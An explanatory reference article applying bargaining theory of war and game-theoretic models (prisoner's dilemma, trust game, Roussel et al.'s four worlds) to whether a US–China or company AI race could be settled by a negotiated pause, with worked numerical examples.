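# Bargaining Theories of War and Whether an AI Race Can Be Negotiated Away

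## Why do states fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Bargaining theory, a branch of international relations scholarship, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, often a piece of territory. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, but fighting kills people and destroys part of what the winner hoped to gain. Bargaining theorists ask why the two governments do not agree beforehand to roughly the division that a war would produce. Several writers have since asked the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China, and a handful of companies, compete to build increasingly capable systems.

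The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Wars are costly, yet they recur. Fearon argues that a government's expectation of a net gain is not enough to explain why it fights. Both sides know in advance that war will bring them some costs, so both would be better off with an agreement that reached the same final division without fighting. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. A solution has to show what kept the two governments from finding or accepting that agreement.

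Another common explanation is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements. Anarchy makes war possible because no such authority can stop a state from attacking, but states still have reason to look for a less destructive way to settle their disputes. An explanation based on anarchy must therefore show how the lack of enforcement prevents a deal. Fearon finds that it does so in some situations but not in others.

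### The costly lottery and the bargaining range

Fearon models war as a lottery in which each side has some chance of winning everything and both suffer losses from fighting. Powell's notation is easier to calculate with. The prize is worth 1, side A wins it with probability p, side B wins it with probability 1 − p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of its value whoever wins. A can then expect p(1 − d) from a war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).

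Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning (p = 0.6) and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2). A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Together they expect only 0.80 because the war destroys the other 0.20. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.48, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 0.32, so A's share must be below 0.68. Any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better than war for both.

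That interval is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is 0.20, the same as the fraction the war would destroy, because the two sides can divide whatever they save by not fighting, on top of what each could expect from war. The range is therefore wider when the war would be more destructive.

The initial division of the prize does not matter much. If A holds only 0.40 today, it would rather fight, since it expects 0.48 from war. B can prevent the war by giving A another 0.08 or slightly more, which leaves B with about 0.52 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from fighting. Powell shows that B will always prefer to make the necessary concession, however large, as long as fighting causes some loss and both sides know all the numbers. Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that even a state that is sure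 to lose has something to bargain with. If A were certain to win (p = 1), it would still expect only 0.80 from war, because B could force a fight that destroyed the rest. B could therefore hope to keep up to 0.20 in a deal.

Fearon's proof needs only three modest conditions. There must be some true probability that A would win, whether or not either government knows it. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to half of it for certain, or favor similar gambles, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The prize must also be divisible into shares of any size. When these conditions hold, a bargaining range exists, and theorists have to explain how two governments could fail to reach a deal within it.

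### Three things that can block a deal

Private information means facts about a party's own strength, progress or resolve that its rival cannot see and that it has reason to misstate. If neither side had reason to misstate these facts, the two could share them and agree on the odds. Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. With d at 0.2, no division can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25, and these two add up to nearly 1.5. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how far its army had improved. It could not use that knowledge in the talks, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning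 harder. Russia kept refusing real concessions over Korea and Manchuria until Japan attacked.

In a commitment problem, a deal can fail even when both sides know all the facts and want it, because at least one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Neither side wanted a war over them. But the Finns expected him to use the stronger position the islands would give him to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states, and he had no way to commit himself not to. Finland refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon claims only that Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have caused or contributed to the war. Anarchy matters here because no higher authority could enforce that promise. Much of the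 later literature concerns cases in which one side is about to grow stronger, and Powell worked out how large and fast that change must be to cause a war.

Issue indivisibility is the claim that a prize cannot be split in any way that satisfies both sides. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Only one prince could be king at a time, but Fearon doubts that this was the obstacle, because states can pay each other, trade concessions, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently kept the peace by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Fearon sees domestic politics as the real barrier, since alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have accepted the arrangement at home. He accepts indivisibility as logically sound but doubts that it explains many wars,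 while Powell argues that it is really a commitment problem.

### What "rationalist" assumes, and what it leaves out

Scholars call these explanations rationalist because they assume that each state behaves like one sensible person. It has consistent preferences, weighs what it could lose and its chances of winning, and does not fight out of rage or for pleasure. Fearon admits that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but clumsier label. He does not think real governments always behave this way. He starts with the ideal case because nobody can tell how much stupidity or bad domestic politics contributes to war without knowing what sensible, unified states would have done.

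The largest omission from Fearon's account is the leader who gains from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though Fearon says he considers such leaders very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli (2007) include them in *Political Bias and War*. They compare the ratio of risk to reward that a war offers the person who decides on it with the same ratio for the country as a whole, and call the gap political bias. Without bias, and with an enforceable treaty, some payment from one country to the other can always avoid the war, but with enough bias there may be no such payment.

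In the worked example, whether a leader's bias leads to war depends on its size. If A's leader suffers none of the destruction, a war is worth 0.60 to that leader instead of 0.48. The range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08, but a deal is still possible. If victory would also keep the leader in office, winning might be worth 1.2 to the leader instead of 1. The war is then worth 0.72, more than the 0.68 that B would concede at most, so the two countries fight even though a settlement would leave both populations better off.

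Another gap in the theory is miscalculation. Two competent military staffs can look at the same facts about a new weapon and reach different conclusions because the world is complicated. Fearon suspects that miscalculation may cause more disagreements about relative strength than secrets do. If secrets about military strength were often decisive, he reasons, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, since the refusal suggests hidden strength. He knows of no clear case in the diplomatic record of a leader doing so, though leaders do often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight.

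The basic model also assumes that peace costs nothing, but states at peace may spend heavily for decades to deter one another. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Fearon (2018) built a model around this spending, in which two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state in its disputes even if it never fires them, so each state has a motive to acquire more. Both can save by limiting the competition, but they can't cut so far that an attack becomes worthwhile, a limit Fearon calls the war constraint. The waste to explain in this model is the arming, which can continue without a war.

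### Racing to build AI, and going to war over it

An AI race has the same structure as that arming contest. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed the best people across a wide range of mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They define superintelligence as AI far more capable than people at almost all cognitive tasks, and suggest it would perhaps be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from one to the other could be short, because AI that is good at research can help build a successor that is even better at it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this loop are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering.

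Governments care who develops superintelligence first because it might give that country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent weapons that no rival can counter, or find a way to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. Fearon doubts that it would. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that nuclear powers would stay vulnerable to one another because a defender has decoys and other countermeasures, and an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming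 strike under real conditions. But governments' beliefs about such an advantage may affect bargaining as much as whether it is actually possible. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could move a state to act even if the strike were technically infeasible.

This raises two separate questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether rivals could agree not to race. An AI race is competition in which rivals develop AI faster, or with less caution, than they would if the others slowed too. Racing plays the role that fighting plays in Fearon's model, as the harmful conduct a deal would avoid. Racing costs money, but Rendall and colleagues worry more about safety. A race leaves less time to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, draws resources away from that work, and tempts developers to loosen restraints. In the worst outcome,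 people would lose control of the technology altogether, and there might be no winner. The bargaining range here is the set of settlements that every party prefers to racing.

The question of racing applies to companies as much as to states. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers. The companies will not invade each other, and those in the same country are subject to its courts, so anarchy describes their position much less well than that of Washington and Beijing.

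The other question is whether a state might go to war to stop a rival's AI. This would be a preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks its rival is about to strike and sees an advantage in striking first. (Delaney uses "pre-emptive" for what these definitions call preventive.) Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks that the United States or China might fear subjugation if it believed the other was on the verge of superintelligence, and notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes resorted to preventive war. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that this would happen here. They point out that both countries have nuclear weapons, that both might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either attacking the other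 over an activity that looks harmless. They do not rule it out, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

A race can end without violence, as most commercial races do, and a state could fear a rival that was about to pull ahead even if that rival was not racing. Racing and war also have different remedies. In Delaney's view, other countries could live with a rival's superintelligence if its owner could somehow guarantee not to trample them and to share the wealth it produced. That guarantee would remove much of the motive for war but might do little to slow anyone down. A pact to slow down would reduce what each side loses by racing, but each might still fear what the other would do if it built superintelligence first.

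## Is there a deal that both AI rivals would prefer to racing?

A war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over and adds nothing to it, so in the bargaining model there is always some settlement that both would prefer. An AI race, by contrast, produces systems that may cure diseases and make both countries richer, perhaps years earlier than a more careful effort would. Rivals that agree to slow down avoid what they would lose by racing, but they wait longer for these benefits. If they would lose more by waiting than by racing, both are better off racing, and the race is not a bargaining failure.

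### What racing costs and what slowing costs

Racing wastes money because two rivals pay separately for much of the same research and each pays extra for speed. Races between companies to develop a product can also cause a loss that economists call rent dissipation. If the first company to launch takes most of the profit, each has reason to launch slightly before the other. The launch date gets earlier until going first is no more profitable than going second, which eliminates the advantage they were competing for. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds this loss into a model of AI. Rent dissipation doesn't happen in every race, because both companies may prefer to wait when a technology is uncertain enough.

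Weaker safety could do far more harm. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat safety as something that slows developers down, since testing a system and releasing it in stages takes time that a close rival may not spend. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for American and Chinese researchers to work together on reducing them. If people then lose control of a superintelligence, both the country that built it and its rival would suffer.

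Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make war more likely. Armed forces would automate faster, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and some states might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race would also raise the chance that a crisis over the island turned into a war.

Not everyone agrees that racing makes AI less safe. In 2024 the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to race, partly because a country with a large lead could give up some of it to do extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for the problem. Aschenbrenner's argument is also weaker in a close race, because neither side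 has much of a lead to give up.

Slowing down means forgoing the benefits that advanced AI would have brought in the meantime, and these could be very large. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone benefits.

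The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a moratorium on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote its warning that if the United States stopped alone, it would delay innovation and give China an enormous advantage. Of these two objections, only the one about innovation also applies to a deal that binds both countries.

Delay may mean giving up less than the most hopeful forecasts imply. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of the research institute RAND argues that countries should judge AI by its net benefit, meaning what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. If early systems often go wrong, a country that waits for safer ones gives up less than it seems to. Jackson also distinguishes the sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of putting it to use. A pact that slowed only development would leave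 businesses and governments free to spread the AI they already have. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that cooperation could bring most of the benefits people expect from racing, at much smaller risk. They also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely.

### A bargaining range for racing

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. It shows how these costs combine.

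Let the prize be worth 1. It includes the benefits of advanced AI and the influence that comes with them. If the race ends safely, side A wins the whole prize with probability p and side B wins it with probability 1 − p. With probability r the race ends in a catastrophe, in which nobody gets the prize and each side also loses C. Each side spends k on racing that it could save under a deal. From a race, then:

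- A expects (1 − r)p − rC − k.
- B expects (1 − r)(1 − p) − rC − k.
- Together they expect 1 − r(1 + 2C) − 2k.

A deal removes the risk r and the spending k, but it forgoes benefits worth f because AI arrives later. That leaves 1 − f to divide. The bargaining range is as wide as the difference between this sum and what the two expect from racing:

width = r(1 + 2C) + 2k − f

In the first term, the 1 stands for the prize that nobody wins after a catastrophe, and 2C stands for the harm to both sides. The chance that A wins, p, cancels out, so which side is ahead affects how the two would have to divide the benefits but not how much they can gain from a deal.

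Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race (p = 0.6), the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent (r = 0.1), and a catastrophe would be as bad for each side as the prize is good (C = 1). Each side wastes 0.05 on racing, while delay under a deal would reduce the prize by 0.1. A expects 0.54 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.39 from the race, and B expects 0.36 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.21. A deal leaves 0.90 to divide, so both sides prefer it to racing if A gets between 0.39 and 0.69. That range is 0.30 wide and includes an even split of 0.45 each.

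Now suppose that the risk is only 1 per cent, each side wastes 0.02, and delay reduces a deal's value by 0.2. The two sides can expect a combined 0.93 from racing but only 0.80 from a deal. No split of 0.80 can give both sides as much as they expect from racing. The formula therefore gives a negative width, −0.13, which means that there is no range.

The second result is easy to overturn. The table changes either the risk or the harm, while keeping p at 0.6 and k and f at their values from the second case.

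| Case | r | C | k | f | A expects from racing | B expects from racing | Left to divide under a deal | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Second case | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.80 | none (−0.13) |
| Second case, higher risk | 0.15 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Second case, worse catastrophe | 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

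The third row uses the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the second case, a deal becomes possible once the risk passes about 5 per cent, so rivals who disagree about r may also disagree about whether there is anything to negotiate.

The fourth row keeps the risk at 1 per cent but makes the catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good. Roussel and colleagues also allow C to exceed 1, because the collapse of civilization or human extinction could far outweigh any strategic gain. They point out that otherwise, uncontrolled superintelligence would be no worse in their model than subordination to a rival.

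Some governments might think catastrophe is no worse than losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the model, C is zero for such a government, and the range in the first case shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. Some range remains because even this government would lose its chance of winning if a catastrophe happened, and it would still waste money on the race.

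Tan reaches a similar result in a model of when rivals choose to deploy AI. The rivals always deploy earlier than a single planner looking after both would. Even a rival that counts its own losses in full ignores the other's, so the cost of ruin to the pair is twice what either considers, like the 2C in the formula. The gap between the rivals' choice and the planner's grows with the cost of ruin and narrows as safety research nears completion. Safety research would narrow the bargaining range too, because it lowers r and so reduces the gain from a deal. Tan also argues that the shared cost doesn't affect when each rival chooses to deploy, so a deal could suit both sides and still not hold.

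### What the model leaves out

Assuming that a deal removes all the risk is generous, because a slower project could also lose control of its AI. If a deal only halved the risk in the first case, from 10 to 5 per cent, the range would shrink from 0.30 to 0.15. The model also has no separate term for war. If war were more likely under racing than under a deal, the range would be wider.

The loss from delay depends on how long the delay lasts. If people value benefits 2 per cent less for every year they have to wait, the loss of 0.1 in the first case corresponds to a delay of about five years and the 0.2 in the second to about eleven. A short pause for testing would mean a much smaller loss than either, while a ban with no end date might mean a much larger one. A government that expects AI to save many lives soon would also see each year of delay as a greater loss.

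In the model, a single winner takes everything. Roussel and colleagues allow for a loser who stays safe and may benefit somewhat from the winner's technology. That loser has less to fear from finishing second and less reason to race. Their model also includes uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

The calculation also leaves out other countries, which a catastrophe would hit as well. Suppose that in the second case the rest of the world would lose 20 in a catastrophe. A 1 per cent chance of one is then an expected loss of 0.20 for those countries, more than the 0.13 that A and B would lose by giving up their race. The other countries could therefore pay the two rivals to stop and still be better off, unless they also lost a good deal from the delay.

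The numbers may be quite different for companies. Tan notes that earlier models of innovation races limit a company's loss to what it has invested. A company that reasons this way will use a small C, however much a catastrophe would harm everyone else, though its managers may care more because they would live through it too. Two companies might therefore see nothing to gain from slowing down when their governments would see a great deal. They might also welcome a slowdown that was bad for the public, because much of the harm from delay would fall on their customers.

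The model also assumes that both sides are already racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt this is true of China, which they say is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. If China is not racing, a deal would save less than the formula suggests. But they warn that China might feel compelled to race if the idea of a race took hold.

### The cost of competing without fighting

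The closest precedent for a wasteful race without a war is the arming contest that *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) treats as a main cost of anarchy. In an older theory, the security dilemma, two states may be content with what they have but arm anyway because neither can be sure that the other is content too. Fearon's mechanism does not depend on this uncertainty. A state that buys weapons to deter its rival has less money for everything else, so peace is worth less to it and war becomes relatively more attractive. The rival then has to buy more weapons to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival as well, and the first state must respond in turn.

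If AI competition works the same way, the United States and China would not end it just by convincing each other that they had no plans for conquest. But the feedback is weaker for AI than for missiles, because much of the money spent on AI goes into products that people buy, whereas missiles produce nothing that people can consume. Only the money a country spends purely to stay ahead makes peace less valuable to it.

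Fearon also finds that when one state comes to value territory more, its rival tends to arm more. By analogy, if Washington decided that superintelligence was worth more than it had thought, Beijing might increase its efforts even if its own view of the technology had not changed.

Weapons also last from year to year, as do chips and research results. *Arming and Arms Races*, an earlier draft paper by Fearon (2011), models two equal states whose arms accumulate. In one possible outcome, they build up until neither could gain enough of an advantage from a single burst of extra building, and then stop. It isn't clear that AI has such a stopping point. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next system, a burst of effort could become more valuable as the technology advances.

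Some writers hope to make competition safer by favoring kinds of AI that help defenders more than attackers, in line with the usual view in international relations that the world is more dangerous when attacking is easier. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model and finds that under certain conditions a greater advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes. Technology that helps defenders may therefore not always reduce the total losses from the rivalry.

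Powell shows how spending to deter a rival can itself lead to war. Suppose two equal states each have yearly resources worth 0.50 and must each spend 0.12 a year to deter the other, leaving 0.38. If one attacks, it has an even chance of taking everything, and the winner no longer needs an army. War destroys a fifth of the total, so the winner has 0.80 a year from then on, and an even chance of that is worth 0.40. A patient state would therefore rather fight than keep spending on deterrence. If deterrence took only 0.08 a year, each state would have 0.42 left in peace and would not attack.

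In general, if two patient states together spend more on deterrence than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war, even when attacking first brings no advantage. Both would do better still if they disarmed and kept 0.50 each, but neither can credibly promise not to attack a disarmed neighbor. Powell therefore counts this as a commitment problem, though it does not require a shift in power.

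President Eisenhower considered this reasoning in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be ready at a moment's notice to inflict greater losses than the Soviet Union could. He feared that if this continued indefinitely, the cost "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The government would then have to consider starting a war at the best time it could choose. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but worried about the cost of maintaining it.

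*International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, a working paper from the economics network CESifo, makes the same comparison but adds trade, which war rules out and a settlement allows. Today nuclear weapons are an even stronger reason not to fight. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy so much that deterrence could hardly cost more than the war, so Powell's mechanism gives neither of them much reason to attack.

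The cost of staying ready could still spoil an agreement to slow down. Each side might keep researchers and data centers in reserve in case the other broke the deal. In the first worked case, if this cost each side the same 0.05 a year it had wasted on racing, the deal would save no money and the bargaining range would shrink from 0.30 to 0.20. If the risk of catastrophe were lower, the same expense could leave no deal that both sides preferred to racing.

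## Would each side stop if the other did?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to suggest that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

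A bargaining range shows that both sides would gain from a deal. Whether they would keep it depends on what each would do once the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. In a trust game, each side prefers restraint if, and only if, it expects the other to show restraint. (Some authors call this a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt.)

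Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, so a deal needs some penalty for breaking it. A trust game has two stable outcomes, mutual racing and mutual restraint, and to choose restraint, each side needs only enough confidence that the other will too.

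### An early model of cutting corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes it, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

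Suppose one team has a capability of 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a score of −0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.4 can win by choosing a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of −0.2. The stronger team can retake the lead by cutting its safety level to 0.65, but the risk of disaster is now 35 per cent instead of 20.

Depending on the numbers, the teams either stay careful or undercut each other like this. Armstrong and his co-authors' model contains no trust game, but Roussel and colleagues got one by changing two of its assumptions. The original model lets teams trim safety by any small amount, whereas Roussel and colleagues make each state either pause or race. The original also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, so the loss from a catastrophe can never exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit.

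### When restraint is the best reply to restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one side races, the payoffs are 2 and 0. Their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side does, but their text implies that the 2 should go to the side that races. With those two numbers swapped, a side should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

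These payoffs illustrate a trust game but don't show that the AI race is one. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when it would be. In their model, two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). Coming first is worth V more than coming second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, but if only one speeds up, the slower country's chance is only x. If either speeds up, both bear an expected harm h.

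When the other country holds back, speeding up raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The game is therefore:

- a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)V > h
- a trust game if (0.5 − x)V < h

If V is 6 and x is 0.2, the gain from speeding up is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. An expected harm of 3 outweighs that gain, but an expected harm of 1 does not. If the other country is already speeding up, both countries bear the harm anyway. Holding back then lowers a country's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so mutual racing is always stable in this model.

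*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, reaches a similar result with fewer quantities. In its model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and whoever builds it causes a catastrophe with probability r and otherwise wins. If a catastrophe is m times as bad as winning is good, the race is a trust game whenever r is above 1/(1 + m). The threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

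The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that a mutual halt would make sense only if the risk were well above 50 per cent. The formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent only when a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good. It leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because it compares building alone with nobody building, and a side doesn't lose to its rival in either case. One reader objected that a leader who hoped AI would prevent death from ageing might value winning very highly, which would push the threshold back up.

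Ash also pointed out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligence already amounts to using it. A side that had paused could not retaliate after its rival succeeded, so misplaced trust would do great harm. Under the post's payoffs, a side facing a risk just above the threshold needs to be very confident that the other will pause too. With m at 9 and a risk of 12 per cent, it should pause only if it is at least 81 per cent sure. At a risk of 20 per cent, 44 per cent is enough. The required confidence does depend on the harm from losing. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44 per cent would rise to 62.

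### Four worlds and their thresholds

Roussel and colleagues give the fullest account of when two states would pause. Their model has five quantities:

- G is the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard, starting from 0 for parity.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost to each state of losing control of superintelligence, on the same scale.
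- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides who wins.
- s is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−G/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ). With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, that is e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the two states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

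If two equal states with W = 1 both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls to 0.5 when C reaches about 1.6, and above that each state would rather pause if the other does.

Pausing against a rival that races is harder to justify, because the state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning. It still gains some safety, since there is no catastrophe if it wins. That gain outweighs the lost chance of victory once C reaches about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in a trust game. The table shows one state's expected payoff for a value of C in each range.

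| C | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Trust game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The trust game is much easier to resolve when C is high. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the other will. That figure falls to 48 per cent when C is 3 and to 13 per cent when C is 6.

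For any gap, the thresholds depend on v, the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With b standing for (1 − s)/σ, a state pauses:

- if the rival pauses, once C ≥ vW(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1
- even if the rival races, once C ≥ vsW(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser keeps some of the benefit, so that W is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also lowers them, because speed then has less effect on who wins. If W stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

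Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four worlds. In Preemption, only mutual racing is stable. This covers the prisoner's dilemma and cases where only one state would race if its rival paused. The Trust world is the trust game. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake. The next table applies their formulas to three gaps, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

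| G | Front-runner's chance at equal pace | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A clear lead can therefore make a mutual pause easier. At a gap of 0.2, the front-runner will pause whatever the laggard does once C passes 1.4, so the laggard doesn't need to trust it. The laggard, however, joins the pause only when C reaches 3.6. A small lead has mixed effects. At a gap of 0.1, a mutual pause first becomes possible when C reaches 2.8 instead of 1.6, but becomes the only stable outcome at 4.3 instead of 8.9.

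Roussel and colleagues base their assumed 15 per cent risk from racing on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and they acknowledge that such surveys are uncertain. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk but gave the same boost in speed, C would have to reach about 6.8, instead of 1.6, before either of two equal states would pause if the other did.

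The pause in the model is also milder than the moratorium it is meant to represent. When both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely, and neither loses anything from the delay. If delay reduced the value of a mutual pause by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.4.

The game also has only two states, and each chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a pause harder to sustain. They suspect that in a longer game, states would pause until further safety work benefited them less than getting ahead of their rival. They also leave out domestic politics, such as a president facing an election.

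C is the cost of losing control as governments perceive it, and Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. These are good evidence that people are worried, but they don't show whether any government puts the cost of losing control at 1.6 times the value of winning.

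### If the race lasts for years

Real rivals can change course as they go. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, in each of which AGI arrives with probability a. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If each country fixes its pace at the start, mutual restraint is stable when:

a/(1 − a) × ((0.5 − x)V − h) < what restraint earns per round − what racing alone earns per round

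The effect of long timelines depends on whether racing or restraint yields more before AGI arrives. In the earlier example with an expected harm of 3, restraint was stable in a single round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, a country will abandon restraint if it gains just 0.14 more per year by racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must gain an extra 1.2 per year. Belief that AGI is far off can therefore undermine restraint when faster development is more profitable, as it may well be for companies selling AI.

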